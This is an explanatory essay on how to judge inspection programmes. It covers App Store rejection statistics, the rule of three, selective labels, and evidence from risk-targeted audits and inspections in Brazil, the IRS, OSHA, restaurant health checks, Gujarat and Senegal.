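Apple reviews every app and every update before it appears in the App Store, which makes this one of the largest mass screens anywhere. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and 2,093,244 rejections, a rate of 23%. The rate was similar the year before, when Apple rejected 1.93 million of 7.77 million submissions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). Apple groups the reasons by the section of its guidelines that the submission broke:

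| Reason | Rejected submissions, 2025 | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 14.9% |
| Legal | 495,673 | 5.4% |
| Design | 415,532 | 4.6% |
| Business | 283,820 | 3.1% |
| Safety | 151,159 | 1.7% |

The shares add up to more than 23% because one submission can break several guidelines.

The yield is high largely because the definition of a find is so wide. The performance section covers crashes, bugs and unfinished apps, and the design section covers copycats and apps that do too little to be worth having. If only the safety section counted, the yield would be 1.7%, lower than the detention rate for white-list ships. (The two finds are hardly comparable, but people do put such percentages side by side.)

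Apple's yield also depends on how it counts, because a developer can submit the same app many times and each submission counts separately. An app that fails three times and passes on the fourth adds four submissions and three rejections, a "yield" of 75% from a single app. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. Updates also count as submissions. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports nearly 800,000 rejections of updates and more than 1.2 million of new apps.

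Developers also lose little when an app is rejected. They can fix the bug and resubmit it, and some probably use the review as free testing. A shipowner whose vessel is detained loses money every day it sits in port, and so has a reason to repair it before the inspector arrives. A screen with only minor consequences for failing will deter little, so its yield will stay high.

The 23% figure covers only the submissions that Apple flags. Apple both wrote the guidelines and decides who has broken them, so the number of sound apps it rejects by mistake is unknown. Apple removed 90,608 apps from the store for fraud in 2025, and MacRumors points out that deceptive apps still sometimes pass the review, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean that few bad apps get through.

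### Three explanations for a yield near zero

When a programme finds almost nothing, the problem may be rare, the test may be missing it, or the prospect of inspection may be deterring it. An authority needs to know which before it changes its inspections. If the problem is rare, the authority can inspect less. If the test is missing the problem, the authority needs a better test, and more inspections with the current one would not help. If the prospect of inspection is deterring the problem, inspecting less would bring it back.

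The yield alone looks the same in all three cases, so the authority has to look elsewhere:

| Explanation | A stronger test on the same subjects | Later failures among subjects that passed | A cut in inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is rare | Finds almost nothing | Few | Changes little |
| The test misses it | Finds many problems | Many | Changes little |
| Inspection deters it | Finds almost nothing | Few, while inspections continue | Problems increase |

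These explanations can also be true together. An inspection may deter the faults that it is good at finding and miss the others.

The lung trial gives unusually clear evidence that lung cancer was rare among low-risk participants. Among the 30% at lowest risk, nobody in either group died of it during a median follow-up of 6.5 years. A tumour that a scan missed would in many cases have killed the patient in that time, so there was hardly anything for a better scan to detect. Across the whole trial, people were assigned at random to CT or chest X-rays, and 87 fewer died of lung cancer in the CT group, so X-rays must have missed tumours that CT found in time to treat. A programme that used only X-rays could have found few tumours and wrongly concluded that the people it screened were healthy.

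When a failure appears after an inspection, the inspectors may have missed the fault, or it may have developed since. Doctors call a tumour that appears between two scans an interval cancer. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers* reports that the NELSON trial found more interval cancers, and more advanced tumours, after a gap of two and a half years than after one or two. Some of these tumours were presumably there at the last scan, while others grew afterwards. Only the tumours that were already there count against the scan, and the remedy for the others is to scan more often. An inspectorate can avoid this ambiguity by planting known faults and counting how many its inspectors find, which measures sensitivity directly, at least for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

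Deterrence is the hardest of the three to establish, because the authority has to change how much it inspects and see what happens. Ideally it would choose at random which subjects to inspect less often. The pandemic created a cruder version of this experiment for the Paris MoU, whose inspections fell from 17,918 in 2019 to 13,169 in 2020. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019 and 2.94% in 2020, then rose to 3.49% in 2021 and 4.27% in 2022, and has stayed near 4% since.

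The increase is consistent with deterrence, if owners neglected their ships once inspectors came less often. But the pandemic also disrupted repairs and crew changes, and it may have altered which ships inspectors could reach. The rate had been nearly 3.9% in 2016 and 2017, when inspections were at full strength, so the low figures of 2019 and 2020 may be the unusual ones. The MoU looked for a particular kind of fault behind the increase and did not find one. The episode therefore falls well short of showing deterrence. The well-behaved London casinos that Hampton described are also weak evidence for it, because the Gaming Board never left some of them uninspected for comparison.

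### What a run of clean inspections proves

Even an inspectorate with a perfect test and no deterrent effect has to decide how many clean results are enough to call a problem rare. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on prevalence at about 3/*n* if *n* random checks find nothing.

The rule takes two lines to derive. If the prevalence is *p*, the chance that one random check finds nothing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the prevalence at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

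(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 95% upper bound on prevalence is about 10% after 30 clean checks, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. A single find raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks. After a clean run, the bound means that any higher prevalence would have produced such a run less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the prevalence is lower, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the checks.

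The Paris MoU's white list applies nearly the same logic. A flag qualifies if its detentions are low enough to show, at the 95% level, that its rate is below 7%. Polish ships had 43 inspections in three years without a detention, and 3/43 is almost exactly 7%. Canada is on the list with 35 clean inspections, for which the rule of three gives 8.6%, because the MoU's formula is an approximation that works less well for small numbers. The Cayman Islands' 299 clean inspections bring the bound down to 1%. Kuwait had 26, also without a detention, which is too few for any list. (Port inspectors do not choose ships by lot, so these bounds are only illustrations.)

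Clean results are weaker evidence when the test misses some problems. If it detects only a share *s* of real problems, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*), so a test with 50% sensitivity needs twice as many clean results to establish the same bound, and a test with zero sensitivity can't establish any bound, however many results are clean.

This makes it very expensive to show that inspections are not worth their cost. The $1 million review in the earlier example had 50% sensitivity and a break-even prevalence of 0.4%. To show that the prevalence was below that level, an authority would need 3/(0.5 × 0.004), or 1,500, reviews that found nothing, at a cost of $1.5 billion. For nuclear weapons in shipping containers, the higher of the two break-even rates was one in 264 million. Ruling out that rate would take about 790 million clean scans, or 66 years of American imports, even with a scanner that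 never missed. An authority screening for something this rare will have to base its decision on other evidence, such as intelligence about who might attempt it.

The rule also fails if the checks are not random. If 300 inspections of well-run bakeries find no problems, the 1% bound applies only to well-run bakeries. Mass screening removes this difficulty for the population it covers, but some subjects may fall outside that population. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that sail through its members' coastal waters without ever calling at a port. Its inspectors cannot board these ships under the normal scheme, so the detention rate would be the same however many of them there were.

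## How much more would targeting find, judged on past data?

An authority can estimate how much more targeting would find before reassigning any inspectors. It builds a risk score from past inspections, works out whom the score would have picked, and counts how many of them turned out to have a problem. But the records contain results only for those whom someone chose to inspect.

### Why inspection records mislead

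In an invented city, inspectors visit all 1,000 butchers every year and fail 10% of them. The city also has 1,000 cafés, but inspectors enter only those that look dirty from the street. They enter 100 and fail 30. A score trained on these records will rate cafés as three times as risky as butchers. But if 18 of the 900 cafés nobody entered would also have failed, the true rate for cafés is 4.8%, less than half the rate for butchers. The records don't include how each café looked from the street, so inspectors following the score would visit the other 900 cafés, where only 2% of visits would find a failure.

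Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known result of a case. The usual example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up in court, so the records cannot show whether detention was necessary. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in fields including medical testing, hiring and financial auditing.

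The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that this often fails here, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. If inspectors never visited some kind of business, the sample has no cases of it to weight. The problem is worse when inspectors saw more than they wrote down, as in the city. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow a score's performance to a range. A single figure requires assuming that the choice of cases depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

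Random audits meet both conditions by design, because a lottery gives everyone in it a chance of selection, whatever inspectors suspect. To test a score, the authority takes the randomly audited subjects with the highest scores and calculates the share that failed. This share estimates the yield from inspecting high scorers in the whole population. The authority should test the score on different audits from the ones it used to build it, since a score can fit chance patterns in its training cases. In the invented city, 200 random audits of cafés would have found about 10 failures, compared with the 60 estimated from the old records.

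### Brazil's lottery for town halls

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities to see how they used federal money. According to *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025), it chose 50 to 60 at a time with the national lottery's machinery, leaving out cities of more than 500,000 people. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spent a couple of weeks in each town and then published a report.

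In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) used these audits to test whether a town's budget can be used to predict corruption. Their 2021 working paper gives the details. They combined the results of 1,481 audits from 2003 to 2009 with 797 budget items, and trained a model that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. On audits it had not seen, the model was right 72% of the time. Given one corrupt town and one clean town chosen at random, it would rank the corrupt one higher 77% of the time.

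They then simulated a policy of auditing the highest-ranked towns. It would have found about 80% more corrupt towns than the lottery did with the same number of audits, or the same number of corrupt towns with 45% fewer audits.

An 80% gain may be larger than it sounds. No score can multiply the yield by more than one divided by the prevalence, because at that point every audit finds something. Before an audit, the mean probability of corruption on the model's own measure was 39.5%. If that is close to the true prevalence, even a perfect score could find only about 2.5 times as many corrupt towns as a lottery, and an 80% gain would mean finding corruption in roughly seven audits out of ten instead of four. At a prevalence of 1%, the limit would be 100 times, so differences in gains between programmes may be due more to prevalence than to the quality of the scores.

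Brazil chose a lottery partly for fairness, and targeting would have changed how often mayors of each party faced an audit. Ash and colleagues therefore also simulated targeting with equal audit rates across parties, which would have found nearly as much corruption as targeting without that constraint.

Targeting may prevent corruption as well as detect it. After audits that found corruption, the model's estimate of corruption in the same town fell by about half of its earlier average, while audits that found none had no effect. This is a reason to send auditors where they are likely to find corruption. But the model estimates corruption from the budget, so the estimate could also fall if a mayor kept stealing but learned to keep tidier accounts. Since 2016, Brazil has used a risk score built from earlier audits to choose some of the municipalities it audits.

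### Tax audits that must both earn and measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs both kinds of audit. Its National Research Program draws about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. Its other audits are narrower and target returns that probably understate the tax due. The IRS trains its main selection formula only on the random audits, which avoids the selective labels problem. It also uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one recent estimate put at $441 billion. But random audits also burden honest taxpayers, and the programme has been shrinking.

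Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much taxpayers underpay on average. They treated the choice of whom to audit as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler has to decide how often to play the machine that has paid best so far and how often to try others that might pay better. Here, an audit is a play and the extra tax it uncovers is the payoff. Unlike the gambler, the IRS also wants to know what the average machine pays.

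The researchers treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the entire population of taxpayers, since every result was known. Each year, a selection rule could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 facts about each return. Results arrived late, so the choices for 2008 could draw only on audits from 2006, and every rule began with two years of random choices. After each year, the rule also had to estimate the average underpayment across all returns. They repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsets of the data.

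| Rule for choosing returns | Extra tax found, 2006–2014 | Audits that found under $200 | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Lottery weighted by risk | $40.5 million | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

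Choosing the highest predictions brought in 3.4 times as much money as choosing at random. The share of audits that found anything rose much less, from 47% to about 63%, so most of the gain came from finding larger sums. But the estimate of the average underpayment under this rule was off by 16%, so a tax authority that relied on it would have misestimated how much money it was missing.

The weighted lottery, which Henderson and colleagues designed, avoids that error. It groups returns by predicted underpayment, draws a group at random with better odds for the riskier groups, and then draws a return at random within the group. Every return therefore has a known chance of selection, and the researchers can correct for it by dividing each result by that chance:

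average underpayment = (1/*N*) × Σ *r*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of returns in the population, *r*ᵢ is the underpayment that the audit of return *i* finds, *p*ᵢ is the chance that the rule would select that return, and the sum runs over the audited returns.

As an invented example, suppose 100 high-risk returns each have a one-in-two chance of an audit and 10,000 low-risk returns each have a one-in-100 chance. The authority audits 50 high-risk returns and finds an average of $2,000. It audits 100 low-risk returns and finds an average of $50. The plain average over the 150 audits is $700. If the authority counts each high-risk result twice and each low-risk result 100 times, it gets $69 per return, which is the correct estimate for the whole population.

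A single surprise can swing the weighted lottery's estimate. If one of those 100 low-risk taxpayers had hidden another $50,000, it would count 100 times over and push the estimate above $550, which is why the lottery has the largest spread in the table. It found about $3 million less than the highest-prediction rule, a difference within the margin of error. Mixing a few random picks into the highest-prediction rule was a cheaper compromise. It cut the error from 16% to 6%, but the remaining error isn't guaranteed to stay small.

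These results do not show how much more the IRS could collect. Its formula is a modified version of linear discriminant analysis, an old and fairly simple way of sorting cases into two groups, and the IRS combines it with other measures and policy aims. The researchers could only compare their methods with the unmodified method, which they call an imperfect proxy for one component of the real system. Their model clearly beat the proxy, but the real system may beat it too.

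The simulated population also differs from the real one. Its audits are more thorough than ordinary ones, but they may still miss much of what the richest taxpayers hide. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions may have worked well partly because the sample was small and varied. Henderson and colleagues warn that with more returns and a larger budget, a rule that never explores could do worse.

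### Water pollution without a lottery

Federal and state regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the US Clean Water Act. They inspect less than 10% of them in a year (Stanford News, 2018). Hino, Benami and Brooks trained a model to predict which facilities would fail an inspection (*Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, 2018). If regulators sent the same number of inspectors to the facilities with the highest predicted risk, they would expect to find more than seven times as many violations.

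The gain shrank when Hino and colleagues added practical constraints. In one version, every facility kept a minimum chance of inspection, as a deterrent. They also kept each state's inspection budget within the state, since Ohio cannot send its inspectors to Texas. With constraints like these, targeting only doubled the number of violations found, which is the figure SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, gives for the study. Doubling that number at no extra cost would still be a large improvement, and it is more realistic than the sevenfold increase, which assumes an agency without these constraints.

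Even the doubling is less certain than the Brazilian result. The model learned from past inspections, which regulators had not chosen at random, and then predicted results for uninspected facilities. If inspectors knew things that weren't in the data, those predictions could be wrong in the same way as the score for cafés. Choosing the facilities with the highest predictions makes this worse, because a facility is more likely to rank near the top if the model overestimates its risk.

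Braza and Krafve (2013), who worked at GAO, proposed a design that would avoid this in *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*. Their simulation divided inspections into a statistical sample, mainly for collecting data, and a risk-based sample. Two models trained on the statistical sample predict how many violations an inspector will find at each facility and how long the visit will take. The agency then ranks facilities by expected violations per hour, so a large plant that would take a week to inspect ranks high only if the inspector is expected to find enough violations to justify the time.

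SIEPR says environmental regulators have been slow to adopt these methods. The E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, is developing models with the Environmental Protection Agency to target Clean Water Act inspections, using satellite data to detect pollution.

### Workplace inspections and the injuries they prevent

Finding a violation prevents harm only if somebody then fixes the problem. To measure the harm prevented, researchers need to compare inspected places with similar uninspected ones, and the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) happened to create such a comparison.

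From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme selected workplaces for inspection by the injury rates they had reported for two years earlier. Each year's primary list held about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates, and a secondary list held the next 7,000 or so. Many local offices could not inspect a whole list, so they entered the number of inspections they could manage, and software drew that many workplaces from the list at random.

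Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces that the software drew for inspection with those it did not. They found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues report that the 16,141 entries in the random sample came from the lists for 2001 to 2010. The workplaces that the software drew had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than the others. But inspectors did not reach all of the drawn workplaces, and later lists brought inspectors to some of the others. After four years, 78% of the drawn workplaces and 28% of the others had been inspected under the programme. The draw therefore raised the share inspected by only about 50 percentage points, so each actual inspection must have had roughly twice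 the effect of being drawn. The published estimate of 9% adjusts for this more carefully.

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, gives a more cautious estimate in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It relies on the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, which found 4% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer per inspection over four years. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This analysis did not adjust for later inspections in the comparison group, so it probably understates the effect.

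Other studies of the same programme neither confirm nor refute the 9%. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), a trial on 2,520 worksites for the Department of Labor, found no significant effect, but it could rule out only reductions of more than about 40%. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for the list. It found fewer injuries in the year after an inspection but no effect in later years, which casts some doubt on a benefit lasting five years.

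The inspections look worthwhile even on the lower estimate. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500, and an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000, or 12 times the cost of an inspection, not counting what employers spend on repairs. Preventing 2.4 injuries is worth about 35 times the cost.

The next step was to ask what other ways of choosing would have achieved. Johnson and colleagues trained their models on half of the random sample, used them to pick workplaces from the other half, and compared injuries at the picked workplaces that the software had drawn with injuries at those it had passed over. They repeated this with 250 different splits and scaled the results up to OSHA's full target lists. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, quotes the results for the same number of inspections:

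| Workplaces to inspect | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

The actual programme was already targeted, so these rules were compared with a stronger baseline than Brazil's lottery. The multiple depends on the method. Johnson and colleagues estimated a 66% gain in an earlier version of the study. The rules also selected only from workplaces already on OSHA's lists, so the results don't show whether inspectors should visit workplaces with low reported rates.

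### Highest risk or largest effect?

The second and third rules in the table have different goals. In another invented example, a foundry would have 20 injuries without an inspection, which would prevent 5% of them, while a warehouse would have 10, and an inspection would prevent 20%. The foundry is riskier, but inspecting it would prevent one injury, while inspecting the warehouse would prevent two. As The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) argues, a regulator that wants to improve safety should in theory inspect where doing so reduces injuries the most.

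The two rules performed similarly at OSHA, probably because workplaces with many injuries also had many that an inspection could prevent. If every inspection removed 9% of injuries, the two rankings would be identical. They differ only because some workplaces respond more than others, and those differences are hard to predict. Nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection, so a model has to estimate the effect by comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, and that estimate is much noisier than a count of injuries.

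One check suggests that the simpler aim, targeting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, may even be the safer choice. For the lists of 2007 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues compared models trained on the earlier lists alone with models trained on all ten years. With both sets of models, assigning an inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted effects. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance.

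Targeting by risk and targeting by expected benefit do not always match so closely. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared them across trials in several fields. People at high risk usually benefited more on average, but benefits varied a great deal among people at the same risk. Targeting by benefit did substantially better when the researchers could estimate benefits reliably, which takes more data than most programmes have. An authority without a large randomised trial will usually do better to target risk, provided that inspections can reduce that risk.

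The first rule in the table captured most of the gain without machine learning. Conversable Economist suggests that a single bad year may be bad luck, while four bad years point to a lasting problem. Size probably matters too, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the alternative rules counted injuries. Counting injuries favours large workplaces, where the same percentage reduction prevents more of them. If large workplaces also take longer to inspect, the gain per inspector hour is smaller than it appears in the table.

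OSHA has not adopted these rules. According to Claims Journal (2025), since May 2025 the programme has again selected workplaces mainly by their reported injury rates, though it now also considers whether those rates have risen over three years.

### What simulations leave out

In a simulation, every inspector goes exactly where the score recommends. Real inspectors also have to deal with long drives and urgent complaints, and they have their own views about where to go. About 22% of the workplaces that OSHA's software selected still had no inspection under the programme four years later, even though the list they came from was simple to explain. Inspectors may be less willing to follow a model whose choices can't be explained.

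Simulations also assume that the people being inspected keep behaving as before. Johnson and colleagues tested this at OSHA's cut-offs. Workplaces just above a cut-off were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Yet among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below, and employers did not seem to be altering their reports to stay below it.

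This is reassuring about the old programme, but employers could hardly have reacted to it, because OSHA did not tell them they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs changed from year to year. Firms have more to react to when they can see or work out their score. Brazil's mayors write the budgets that the model uses, and employers fill in the injury reports that OSHA uses. OSHA seems alert to this, since its current programme also selects workplaces that report suspiciously low injury rates or send no report.

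Models may also become less accurate as conditions change. The OSHA models trained on lists up to 2006 still worked on the lists of 2007 to 2010, but those covered the same kinds of workplace under the same programme. The Brazilian model was trained on audits that ended in 2009, and new kinds of fraud may show up differently in budget data. Once an authority uses a score to choose inspections, it can repeat these calculations only if it continues to choose some inspections at random.

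## Do the gains hold when programmes act on the scores?

The simulated gains, such as the 80% for Brazil's town halls, assume that a score works as well on new cases as on old ones and that inspectors follow it. Live tests check both assumptions, but there have been only a few, and their results are much more mixed than those of the simulations.

### Finding restaurants through search records

In 2016 and 2017 the health departments of Las Vegas and Chicago sent inspectors to restaurants that a Google model called FINDER had flagged. The model uses the search and location records of people who have agreed to share their location. It estimates how likely each search is to be about food poisoning, based on the search's words and results, then calculates what share of each restaurant's visitors made such a search within three days of leaving.

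Sadilek, Caty and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learned epidemiology*, checked the first step against the ratings that three doctors and three people without medical training gave to 15,000 searches. Given one search about food poisoning and one about something else, the model would rank the food poisoning search higher 85% of the time.

Each morning the two cities received a list of suspect restaurants. Inspectors visited them under the usual protocol without knowing which visits FINDER had prompted, so they had no reason to look harder at those kitchens. They made 132 such visits over a few months in each city and found 52.3% of the restaurants unsafe, meaning they received a grade reflecting a serious violation, compared with 22.7% in 9,495 routine inspections over the same periods.

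Part of that gap comes from the type of restaurant. Both cities classify restaurants by how they prepare food. A restaurant that cooks food, cools it and reheats it on a later day is high-risk, and one that only serves ready-to-eat food is low-risk. High-risk restaurants fail routine inspections more often than the rest, and they made up 64% of FINDER's list, compared with 53% of the other inspections.

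| Risk level | FINDER visits | Unsafe, FINDER | Unsafe, routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 84 | 50.0% | 32.2% |
| Medium | 39 | 59.0% | 20.9% |
| Low | 9 | 44.4% | 7.3% |
| All | 132 | 52.3% | 22.7% |

To remove this effect, Sadilek and colleagues used a regression that compares restaurants in the same city and at the same risk level, which gave an odds ratio of 3.16 (95% confidence interval 2.22 to 4.51). They describe restaurants flagged by FINDER as 3.16 times as likely to be unsafe, which overstates the difference. Odds are the number of unsafe restaurants divided by the number of safe ones, and when failures are common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of percentages. If routine inspections had covered FINDER's mix of risk levels, about 27% of them would have found an unsafe restaurant, so FINDER's yield per inspection was a little under twice the routine rate.

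FINDER didn't select restaurants at random, so even after the adjustment, the ones it selected may have differed from the others in ways that city and risk level don't capture. For example, many FINDER visits were the restaurant's first inspection of the year, and a kitchen that nobody has checked for a while may have more violations. This hardly matters to a health department that only wants to find dirty kitchens, but it does matter for working out how much of the gain came from the search data and how much the department could have achieved by visiting overdue restaurants first.

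FINDER also did better than complaints, though less clearly. In Chicago, 52.1% of FINDER's inspections found an unsafe restaurant, compared with 39.4% of complaint inspections, and the difference was barely statistically significant after adjustment. Complaints may be less accurate because customers blame the last place they ate. By FINDER's own estimates, an earlier restaurant was more likely to be the source in 38% of cases.

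The trial tested only the top of FINDER's list. The 132 visits it prompted found 69 unsafe restaurants, while the other 10,786 inspections found 2,662, so a city that made only the FINDER visits would have missed nearly all the unsafe restaurants. Visiting more of the list would have found more of them, though probably at a lower rate per visit. Sadilek and colleagues, three of whom worked for Google, recommend FINDER as a supplement to existing inspections. The law requires one or two visits a year to every restaurant, so FINDER mostly changes when a visit happens, and a wrong flag does little harm.

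### When inspectors override the list

Inspectors had to make most of the routine visits in that comparison anyway. A harder test of a score is to compare the restaurants it ranks first with the ones inspectors would put first. Boston ran that test in February and March 2016, and *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes the design.

The city's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but had too little time. At the start of each of four two-week periods, they ranked the restaurants in their own ward in the order they planned to inspect them. The city then made two more rankings. One ranked restaurants by their average number of violations at past inspections. The other used a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained on the inspection records and on reviews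 and business details from Yelp. The city took the top restaurants from all three rankings, shuffled them into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it. Inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

Boston gives each violation points for severity: one for a minor fault such as standing water, two for a critical one such as fruit flies, and five for a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, compared the restaurants that each method had put in its top 20:

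| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points when inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The algorithms' picks had about 70% more violation points than the inspectors' own. The simple average did almost as well as the model with all the Yelp data, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own.

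By a rough calculation from these figures, inspectors made 228 visits to restaurants that only one method had ranked in its top 20.

| How inspectors spend the 228 visits | Average points per visit |
|---|---|
| Only on their own picks | 6.8 |
| As they actually did | 8.0 |
| In proportion to the names on the lists | 8.8 |
| On all the algorithms' picks first, then their own | 11.3 |

Overriding the list reduced the gain by about 0.8 points per visit. The list's design reduced it more, because nearly 60% of the names in this group were the inspectors' own picks. Even if inspectors had followed the list exactly, they would have achieved less than half of the possible gain.

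The calculation assumes that the unvisited restaurants were as dirty as the visited ones. Inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so the selective labels problem arises in this live test too. If they skipped the algorithms' picks that they knew to be clean, the true gain is smaller. Glaeser and colleagues looked for signs of this. The algorithms' picks that inspectors visited ranked no higher than the other restaurants they visited, and violations did not vary much with rank. That is reassuring, but inspectors may still have chosen restaurants using knowledge that was not in the data. Glaeser and colleagues accept that the unvisited restaurants may have been much cleaner.

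Inspectors most often gave distance as their reason for overriding the algorithms. The records give this little support, because an uninspected restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. Inspectors were also not significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding the most serious violations. They seem to have followed rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated chains, seafood and older businesses with violations, and the restaurants that inspectors alone ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for the algorithms' picks. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other aims of the department, but without improving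 the outcomes.

Departments also have reasons to be careful with the algorithms. Some inspectors are stricter than others, so a restaurant's record partly reflects who inspected it. Glaeser and colleagues also found that the algorithms were more likely to rank restaurants serving ethnic cuisine highly, and some inspection departments are sensitive about that. A department that wants to limit such differences has to build the limit into the ranking.

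Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years and then went back to its old system. Interviews with 29 other American departments suggest that this was typical. Seven used some kind of data-driven ranking, and every department that had tried a sophisticated one had dropped it for something simpler. All 29 left the final choice to inspectors. One department had a tool that it considered clearly better than its inspectors at finding violations, but 39% of its 36 inspectors never used it. Three quarters of the departments were behind on their inspections. Most departments without a ranking believed they lacked the data for one, even though each had its own inspection records, which were all the data that Boston's simple average needed.

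### When inspectors choose better

In Boston the inspectors' judgement was the weak point, but two studies from poorer countries found the opposite. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the environmental regulator decided for itself which factories to inspect for pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator on a randomised trial, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and left the other group's inspections unchanged.

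Plants in the first group complied only slightly more often. The extra visits had found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues suspected that this was why the extra visits achieved so little, since inspecting a plant that already complies takes a day and changes nothing.

But the trial both added inspections and took away the regulator's choice of where those inspections went. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator receives an imperfect signal of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction in pollution. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. The model showed that the regulator targeted heavily, with half the plants receiving less than one inspection a year while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations,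 inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That factor of three comes from the model; the trial did not measure it directly. The trial did show that a large number of randomly assigned inspections had little effect. This supports targeting, though by officials and not by a statistical score.

The regulator achieved these results despite poor information about how much plants polluted. To see how that is possible, suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and the regulator has a list of 20 suspects that includes 6 of them. Visits to the suspects would find an extreme polluter 30% of the time, compared with 10% for random visits, but would miss the 4 that are not on the list. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

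Their result also lets us estimate roughly how much a programme loses by making some inspections at random, as Hampton recommended. If a random inspection reduces pollution by a third as much as a targeted one, a programme that makes one visit in ten at random gives up about 7% of its effect on pollution. That loss seems small for a regulator whose main weakness is not knowing who pollutes, provided that the random visits improve its information about the plants it doesn't target.

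In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and an algorithm chose the other half, using a transparent risk score built from newly digitised records. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones they had chosen, and that the algorithm's audits found 47% less evasion. Another version of the paper gives figures of 18 points and 89%, and adds that the algorithm's audits were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The two evasion figures are too far apart for either to be treated as precise, but both versions favour the inspectors' selections.

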